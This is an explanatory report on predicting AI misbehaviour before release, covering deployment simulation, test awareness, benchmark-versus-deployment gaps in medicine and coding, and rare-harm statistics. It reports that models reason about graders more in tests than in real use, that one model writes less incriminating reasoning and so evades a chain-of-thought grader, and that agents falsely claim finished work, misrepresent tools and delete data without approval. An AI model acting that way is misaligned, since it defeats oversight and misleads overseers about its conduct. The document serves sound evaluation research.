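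The first factor compares the same model in the same simulated environment on two sets of conversations, so it measures the error from the change in inputs. The second compares simulated and real answers to conversations from the same deployment, so it measures the error from the environment. For example, if the forecast were 10, the own rate 20 and the realised rate 15, the factors would be 0.5 and 1.33. The change in inputs would halve the forecast and the simulated environment would inflate it by a third. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast would be two-thirds of the realised rate.

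The largest errors came mostly from the simulation environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. If so, the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran through different software from live ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a browser, which may explain why it was the behaviour affected.

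The inputs mattered less, though the test was an easy one in this respect. The old and new conversations came from the same product a few months apart. Within a single deployment, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations available. (OpenAI also altered the models' standing instructions during this time, so not all of the variation came from users.)

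### Correcting for the environment in advance

OpenAI does not have to wait for a release to measure the environment error. It can have the old model answer messages from its own deployment and compare the result with the old model's real rate. If the error is similar for the new model, it can be divided out:

corrected forecast = simulated new rate × (real old rate / simulated old rate)

For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 and the realised rate was 56.0, so the simulation was too low by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by this factor gives 54.4, which is much closer to the realised rate of 63.4. Across all nine categories with difficult prompts, the correction reduces the median error from a factor of 1.49 to 1.25. However, it improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged, so the evidence for it is encouraging but limited. Like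 the log-log line, it uses a previously measured bias to correct a new forecast, but it assumes a constant factor instead of estimating a slope, so it needs only one measured domain per category.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same idea. It compares simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both simulations cancel, and reports the predicted change, such as 40% more disallowed sexual content. It also reports the environment error for GPT-5.5, which had a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

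According to the card, OpenAI could not check the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. A practical weakness of the approach is that a measured bias applies to only one version of the test, so it must be measured again when the test is improved.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, the test results will be too optimistic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

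Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For ordinary tests, including a software-repair benchmark and a mathematics competition, the copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The obvious clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

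The researchers also searched the chains of thought for reasoning about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming. It appeared in 62% to 76% of the records from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 answers when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 99% of the time in ordinary tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1 per 100,000. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate is 94.6. In the simulation, where it suspects a test 5.1% of the time, the rate is 94.9, so the bias almost disappears. This example assumes that the model suspects a test as often while working as the copy does when asked directly, which is probably too pessimistic about the ordinary tests.

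Some suspicion of being tested is also normal in deployment. In a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter explains that models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated conversations. Removing all such errors and changes from a test would therefore make it less realistic.

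### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is harder to replay. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex.

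The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The misbehaviour rates of simulated and real GPT-5.4 were also similar.

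The simulation may become less realistic as models improve. When GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge, OpenAI found that it chose the simulated version 42% of the time. The simulation still correctly predicted the direction of change. It showed more serious overreach than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without approval, and monitoring of internal use found an increase of similar size.

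OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the grader judges misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore come from the grader missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. Comparing two simulations cancels a grader's errors only if the grader is equally good at detecting misbehaviour in both models.

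### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether evaluators could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by volunteers in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models wrote the final answers to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower misbehaviour rate 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

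Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 1 to 110 per 100,000. This is precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate, although no such behaviour existed when people wrote the messages.

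Predictions from a public dataset are much less accurate for uses of AI that people have only recently taken up. In six categories connected with agents and tools, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. A public dataset is therefore a measured domain that becomes less representative of current use every year.

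Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This agreement supports the order of the models, but it can't be used to estimate the bias for any of them because nobody outside those companies knows how often their models misbehave in use.

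### What the rates measure, and where the method runs out

OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the graders and reported the results, and nobody else can repeat the main study without its private data. Both published corrections made the simulation look worse compared with the alternatives, which is a good sign, but an audit by an outsider with access to the logs would be more reassuring.

Both rates in each comparison come from an AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking. If it misses half of all harassment both before and after release, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 can match a realised rate of 10 when the true rate is 20. The comparison therefore tests whether the graded rate stays the same after release, and humans have to check the grader to establish whether that rate is accurate. Changes in measurement can also be larger than changes in behaviour. OpenAI forecast about 56 harassing answers per 100,000 for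 GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the latter's card, but simulations that compared the two models directly found no significant change in harassment.

The method simulates only one answer at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but a new model's answers might still lead to conversations that users never had with the old one. According to OpenAI, the method also cannot estimate the rate of behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which needs other tests.

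The main obstacle in an uncovered domain is that deployment simulation starts from earlier traffic. The law firm that wants an agent to draft contracts has no conversations with an earlier agent to replay. It could use emails that clients sent to its lawyers, but people may explain less to a lawyer who knows them than to a machine. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A small supervised pilot would give the firm its first few hundred real requests. The firm could replay these with every later version of the agent and have lawyers grade the drafts. It would then have to guess only how future requests will differ from those in the pilot.

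## Medical advice and software repair: gaps caused by people and acceptance standards

OpenAI's forecasts and its realised rates both describe what the model writes. In many deployments, success also depends on a person who acts on the model's answer or decides whether it is good enough. Researchers have measured the resulting gap in medical advice and in software repair, so we can ask whether the bias in one would have predicted the bias in the other.

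### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those decisions, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer about the cause was correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

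The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 answers. The models also answered the same questions on their own, given the full text of the scenario. In another test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each of the three models.

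| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used a model. Its odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model, which corresponds to a success rate of up to about 48%.

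If a health service had used the models' own scores to predict how well the public would do, the evaluation bias would have been at least 60 points for naming conditions and about 12 for choosing what to do. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because people listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has more chances of including a correct one. Longer answers don't help with the course of action, which is a single choice.

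Communication between users and models failed in both directions. Models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 transcripts Bean and colleagues read, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In one case, two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

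Users were then only slightly better than random choice at picking out the correct suggestions. Of the conditions that the models mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers.

Models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well their users did. On 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, models sometimes scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Simulated patients' results were closer to real people's on average, but their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success in it, so they could not be used to identify which scenarios were dangerous.

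### Task and outcome assumptions

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) uses this study to classify the assumptions behind a benchmark. Task assumptions are about the conversations, for example that patients write like doctors or that one message is enough. Evaluators can test these by comparing a sample of deployment conversations with the benchmark. Outcome assumptions are about what happens after or outside the conversation, for example that users follow correct advice or that answers doctors judge to be good lead to better treatment. Testing these requires data on people's decisions or health.

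They split the gap in naming conditions by relaxing one assumption at a time:

1. With complete, doctor-written scenarios, the models are right 95% of the time.
2. With single messages written by users, this falls to 83%, a loss of 12 points.
3. With full conversations, it falls to 64%, a loss of 19 points.
4. When the user gives the final answer, it falls to 34%, a loss of 30 points.

The third step is surprising because the model can ask for missing facts during a conversation. One possible reason is that several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to list other conditions.

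The size of each loss depends on the order of the steps. Suppose conversation lowers the score by only 5 points when the user has all the doctor's information. If evaluators introduced conversation first, they would attribute 5 points to it and 26 to the users' wording, although the total would still be 31. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the split as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first.

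Their shorter article, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), attributes the last 30 points to whether patients follow the model's advice, which it says even a perfectly designed benchmark can't capture. But the 30 points are what remains after the other steps, so they also include any effect of scoring longer and shorter lists the same way. The people in the study were paid to act out a written scenario and were not ill, so even the 34% is only an estimate of how real patients would do.

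A newer study, *SymptomAI* (2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of a symptom-checking assistant. Clinicians then assessed the assistant's diagnoses. This design can test task assumptions on a large scale, but the accuracy of a diagnosis does not show whether the user acted on it.

Raman and colleagues also propose that benchmark designers publish a card listing their assumptions, so that a hospital can check which ones hold for its patients. A study of software repair contradicts their claim that evaluations are representative of deployment in coding, unlike in healthcare, because developers can run the software in a closed test environment.

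### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a code change, called a patch, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the code.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 of the problems. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one problem.

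Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. On average, the grader's pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before this correction and 24.2 points above it afterwards.

These two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives a corrected acceptance rate of 34%, which is 24 points below the pass rate. So maintainers would still reject about 24 of every 58 passing patches, a share METR describes as roughly half.

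The correction is uncertain because the 68% acceptance rate comes from 47 patches, which gives it a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's intervals do not account for this uncertainty. The corrected gap would be 16 points at a 55% acceptance rate and 30 points at 81%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones and never accept bad patches.

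The size of the evaluation bias depends on what counts as success. A company that wants to know how many patches a maintainer will accept at the first attempt should use the 34.9-point gap, because the maintainer's inconsistency is part of that domain. The 24.2-point gap is the better estimate if success means that a patch deserves to be merged.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or did not fix the problem, despite passing the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

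METR does not claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. Maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks. They were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

Other conditions could move the acceptance rate in either direction. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. METR's maintainers did not know who or what had written each change, so its figures leave out most of this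 effect. But *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the AI-written reorganisations it studied. These were a different kind of change from METR's, and developers can discard or revise an agent's poor work before they submit it.

### Predicting one gap from the other

An evaluator who knew only the software bias of 24 points and applied it to medical advice would underestimate the medical bias by 37 points. Subtracting the medical bias of 61 points from the software pass rate of 58% would predict that maintainers accept −3% of patches, which is impossible.

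Both gaps involve what Raman and colleagues call an outcome assumption, but they have different causes. In medicine, the loss occurred because users didn't recognise or repeat a correct answer. In software, experts recognised faults that the tests had missed. It is therefore a coincidence that the 30 points Raman and colleagues attribute to the assumption in medicine are close to the 24 in software. Neither training patients to use chatbots nor making the automated grader stricter would reduce both gaps.

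In the least-squares calculation, medical advice has a sensitivity of 1 to user interaction and 0 to strict acceptance, and software repair has the reverse. The covariance between their biases is therefore (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) times the variance of the sources, which is 0, so their similarity is also 0. Similarity weighting would exclude the software result. Least squares would give it no weight and return the prior, a bias of 0 with all of its original uncertainty. This estimate is useless as a forecast, but its wide uncertainty correctly shows that the medical bias is still unknown.

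The danger comes when nobody has listed user interaction as an error source. Suppose the evaluator lists only strict acceptance, with a prior standard deviation of 30 points, and guesses that medical advice is half as sensitive to it as software repair. METR's 24.2 points have a standard error of 2.7. The shared variance is 0.5 × 900 = 450, so

estimated bias = 450 / (900 + 2.7²) × 24.2 = 12.0 points

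remaining variance = 225 − 450² / (900 + 2.7²) = 1.8

The 95% interval runs from 9.4 to 14.6 points, but the measured bias is about 61 points. Allowing for residual bias with a standard deviation of 5 points in each domain would widen the interval only to about 0 to 23 points.

No choice of weights can correct this. The bias in the uncovered domain is *s·e + t·h*, where *e* is a source of bias that also acts in the measured domains, *h* is one that does not, and *s* and *t* are the domain's sensitivities to them. The measured biases do not contain *h*, so no weighted average of them does either. Least squares updates the estimate of *h* only through its covariance with the measured biases. That covariance is zero, so *h* keeps its prior mean and variance however many more software projects are measured. If *h* tends to be large where *e* is large, the measured biases do carry some information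 about *h*, but knowing how strongly the two are related requires having observed them together.

Measuring a source of bias in one group of users may not be enough either. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The trial measured the benefit of having a model, not an evaluation bias. But it suggests that people with medical training lose much less of a model's accuracy when they use it than the public does, so a sensitivity estimated from either group would be a poor guide to the other.

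Even within software, the gap measured on some projects can fail to predict the gap on another. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The average of the first two is 20.8, which underestimates the pytest gap by 22 points, far more than sampling error would explain. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches and another reviewed all the Sphinx patches, so the difference could come from the project or the reviewer.

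Both studies leave out some sources of error. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, examined 28 cases where AI systems did well on benchmarks but were less useful in practice. One recurring fault they identify is mistaking immediate performance for lasting ability, as when programmers lose skills by relying on an assistant. Neither Bean and colleagues nor METR followed people over months, so combining their results would not help estimate this error.

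### Small pilots

The best response to this problem is to measure the missing source directly, which can take few participants when the gap is large. If 50 people try a medical chatbot and 34% of them name a relevant condition, the 95% interval runs from 21% to 47%, which is enough to reject a prediction that 95% would name one. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 345 people, and ±2 points about 2,150. The participants also need to face a range of problems, because if all 50 had the same headache, the result would mostly reflect the effect of that headache.

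A small study revealed the gap in software before the larger one did. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two other open-source projects. The agent's patches passed the tests 38% of the time. Researchers then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. The later study told maintainers to ignore that fault, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a developer who had read those four patches would have learned why passing the tests was not enough.

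The evaluator should not simply add the pilot's result to the old calculation as one more measurement. In the medical example, the evaluator had estimated a bias of 12.0 points with a variance of 1.8. A pilot with 50 people gives 61 points with a variance of about 45. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 13.9 points, which barely reflects the pilot. The estimates are about seven standard deviations apart, so the evaluator should conclude that the bias model is missing an error source. Adding user interaction as an error source, with a prior standard deviation of 30 points, changes the combined estimate to 58.7 points.

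A developer with a current model would need a pilot anyway, because both sets of results are for older models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. METR's patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest from 2025. Newer models may ask patients better questions or write cleaner code, but the developer can't tell from the old results by how much. METR found that the corrected gap grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR used only the models that led the benchmark at release, the gap grew by 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain.

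A pilot also measures only the sources of error present in it. For example, volunteers with a written scenario are not frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions once models succeed with scenarios. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers can sometimes change the deployment instead, for example by adding reminders so that patients follow correct advice more often. Developers would then have to include the reminders in the pilot.

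## Rare harms: what a safety test without failures shows

A pilot with 50 people can reveal a gap of 61 points, but it will usually miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Even if nobody in the pilot is harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 5.8%. Safety benchmarks are larger. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and a model that refuses all of them has zero failures.

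If a share p of such prompts causes a failure, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model has no failures on 520 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, so a million uses could still produce up to about 5,700 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same bound. The bound applies only to uses that resemble the test prompts. A model might refuse every blunt request in AdvBench and still answer disguised ones.

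### How far a clean test should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how much a developer should learn from a clean test. Take two hypotheses: the harm rate is p, which is unacceptable, or p/2, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

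Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of the unacceptable rate before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. Suppose a developer considers both rates equally likely and then sees no failures in 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, and the probability of the unacceptable rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%, because a test without failures was likely at either rate (59% at the unacceptable rate and 77% at the acceptable one).

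To divide the odds by a factor F, the test needs Λ = 1/F. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln F / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]

For small p, the denominator is about p/2, so n is about 2 · ln F / p. A harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many prompts:

| Effect of a clean test on the odds | Prompts needed, 1% against 0.5% | Prompts needed, 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
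| Divides them by 2 | 138 | 1,386 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 |
| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 |

The right factor depends on how bad each mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both rates start out equally likely, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall by a factor of 100. For a harm rate p of 0.01%, this takes 92,097 prompts without a failure. If a test is limited to 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 0.0014%. Both the number of prompts and this threshold would roughly halve if the acceptable rate were zero instead of p/2.

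Kaur also says that at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Both results are evidence for the lower rate here, so the clean run is not outweighing a result that points the other way. We would expect 5.2 failures at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%, so even one failure is fewer than expected at either rate, and Kaur notes later in the paper that this result is reassuring too. A single failure points to the higher rate but is weaker evidence than a clean run only for harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

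The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to lower the odds as much for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety. Evaluators can measure the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur says that laboratories almost never report it.

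These success rates are illustrative, not measured in real campaigns. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies benefit if customers value skilled attackers over fixed prompts. The mathematics is elementary, though, so readers can check it.

### Prompts that fail together

All these sample sizes assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write a few requests and then vary the wording. If the 520 prompts were 26 versions of each of 20 requests, and the model always treated all versions of a request alike, the test would have only 20 independent trials. The upper bound would then be 13.9% instead of 0.57%.

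Real prompts are less closely related. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.1%. Kaur regards this correction as a first approximation and recommends modeling the dependence directly. Similarly, 100 messages from an expert attacker count as one trial if each is based on the reply to the last.

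Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so those four prompts could account for 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response is what matters to users, but as Kaur points out, nobody can calculate it from the card.

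A few prompts often cause most of the failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that with three answers per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, while some prompts failed all three times. Three harmless answers do not prove that a prompt is harmless, because a prompt with a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer will still produce three harmless ones 73% of the time.

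### Far from ordinary chat, but perhaps close to attacks

Kaur also measured how closely safety benchmarks resemble ordinary use by comparing prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, a 400-prompt benchmark, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words and word pairs, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the ordinary messages. Similarities computed from a neural network's representations of the texts were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.055.

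Safety benchmarks are therefore a poor sample of ordinary chat, but their designers wanted them to resemble attacks. Real traffic also includes harmful requests and deliberate attacks, some of them in translation, in code or disguised as role play. AdvBench's similarity of 0.057 to ordinary chat doesn't show how well it represents these attacks, because a test made up entirely of real attackers' messages could score just as low, and so could a test of clumsy requests that no serious attacker would send. To find out which of these AdvBench is closer to, evaluators would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

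Even a good measure of distance would not give the evaluation bias in percentage points, because tasks with similar descriptions can have very different success rates, as the forecasts of benchmark scores showed. A test without failures puts no limit on failures for kinds of prompt it did not include. If such prompts make up 1% of use and the model fails on all of them, the upper bound for a million uses rises from 5,700 failures to about 15,700.

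### Forecasting the most dangerous query

When a safety test finds no failures, a query the model would almost never answer harmfully counts the same as one it could easily have answered harmfully. To distinguish them, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic, estimate the probability p that the model will produce a harmful output for each query, even if it has not yet done so. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

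The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

One query in n scores above Q(n), so S is 1/n at that point, and

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which contradicts its previous line.) The program estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Converting Q(n) back gives the forecast p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))) for the most dangerous of n queries.

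Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% each have at least a 0.01% chance of causing a harmful output, and the most dangerous query has a 0.1% chance. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. For 100,000 queries, the forecast for −ln p is 6.91 × 0.75² = 3.89, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. (Here a is −8.0 and b is −22.4.) The developer would expect one of the 100,000 queries to be about 20 times as dangerous as any in the test.

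Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, at least one harmful output is almost certain.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked most of these forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer or keyword. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors.

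| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20 | 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its errors are still large. For the most dangerous query, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth. The average error was a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts were off by a factor of thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those based on the normal distribution.

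The choice of test queries strongly affects the forecast because only ten of them determine the line. With 100 test queries, the average error for the most dangerous query was a factor of about 105, and with 1,000 it was about 22. For the share of queries above a threshold, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error from a factor of 6 to 2.4, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

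The method did better in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts for the most dangerous query were off by a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test instead would have been off by a factor of 3. The forecasts extended to at most 10,000 queries.

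Measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number by steering the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. This doesn't make the set of queries more representative.

### Too low for all eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' messages from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the most dangerous message was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 messages for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

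They identify two assumptions that can fail. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, and the test may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. If one message in 1,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a random sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, while a sample of 2,050 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. When the smaller sample contains none, the line describes only the less dangerous messages. This can happen even when both samples come from the same source, as they did here.

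The fitting procedure has the opposite tendency. It treats the highest test scores as slightly more common than they are on average, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too high. This may help explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow a line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, which a developer may not have for a new domain.

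### More attempts at the same task

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a dangerous task with four milestones. Evaluators started the agent ten times from a prepared position before each milestone, and it failed all 40 times. If the success rate is the same at each milestone, it could still be as high as 8.8%, because an agent with that rate would have a 2.5% chance of failing 40 times in a row.

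The risk from further attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The 40 failures then support a completion probability of at most 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the 40 failures support the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts. At a success rate of 8.8%, an agent with 100 attempts would have at most a 0.6% chance of finishing if failures reset it, but about a 98% chance if it kept its progress.

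Both limits assume that an agent starting from a prepared position is at least as likely to pass the next milestone as an agent that reached that position on its own. The test does not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated how often agents completed whole tasks.

### More queries are not a new domain

The extreme-value formula predicts the effect of more queries of the same kind. Its constants a and b describe one model on one source of queries. A new source may have different constants, and increasing n in the old formula does not reveal them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes the method as requiring access to the distribution of inputs after deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in that distribution.

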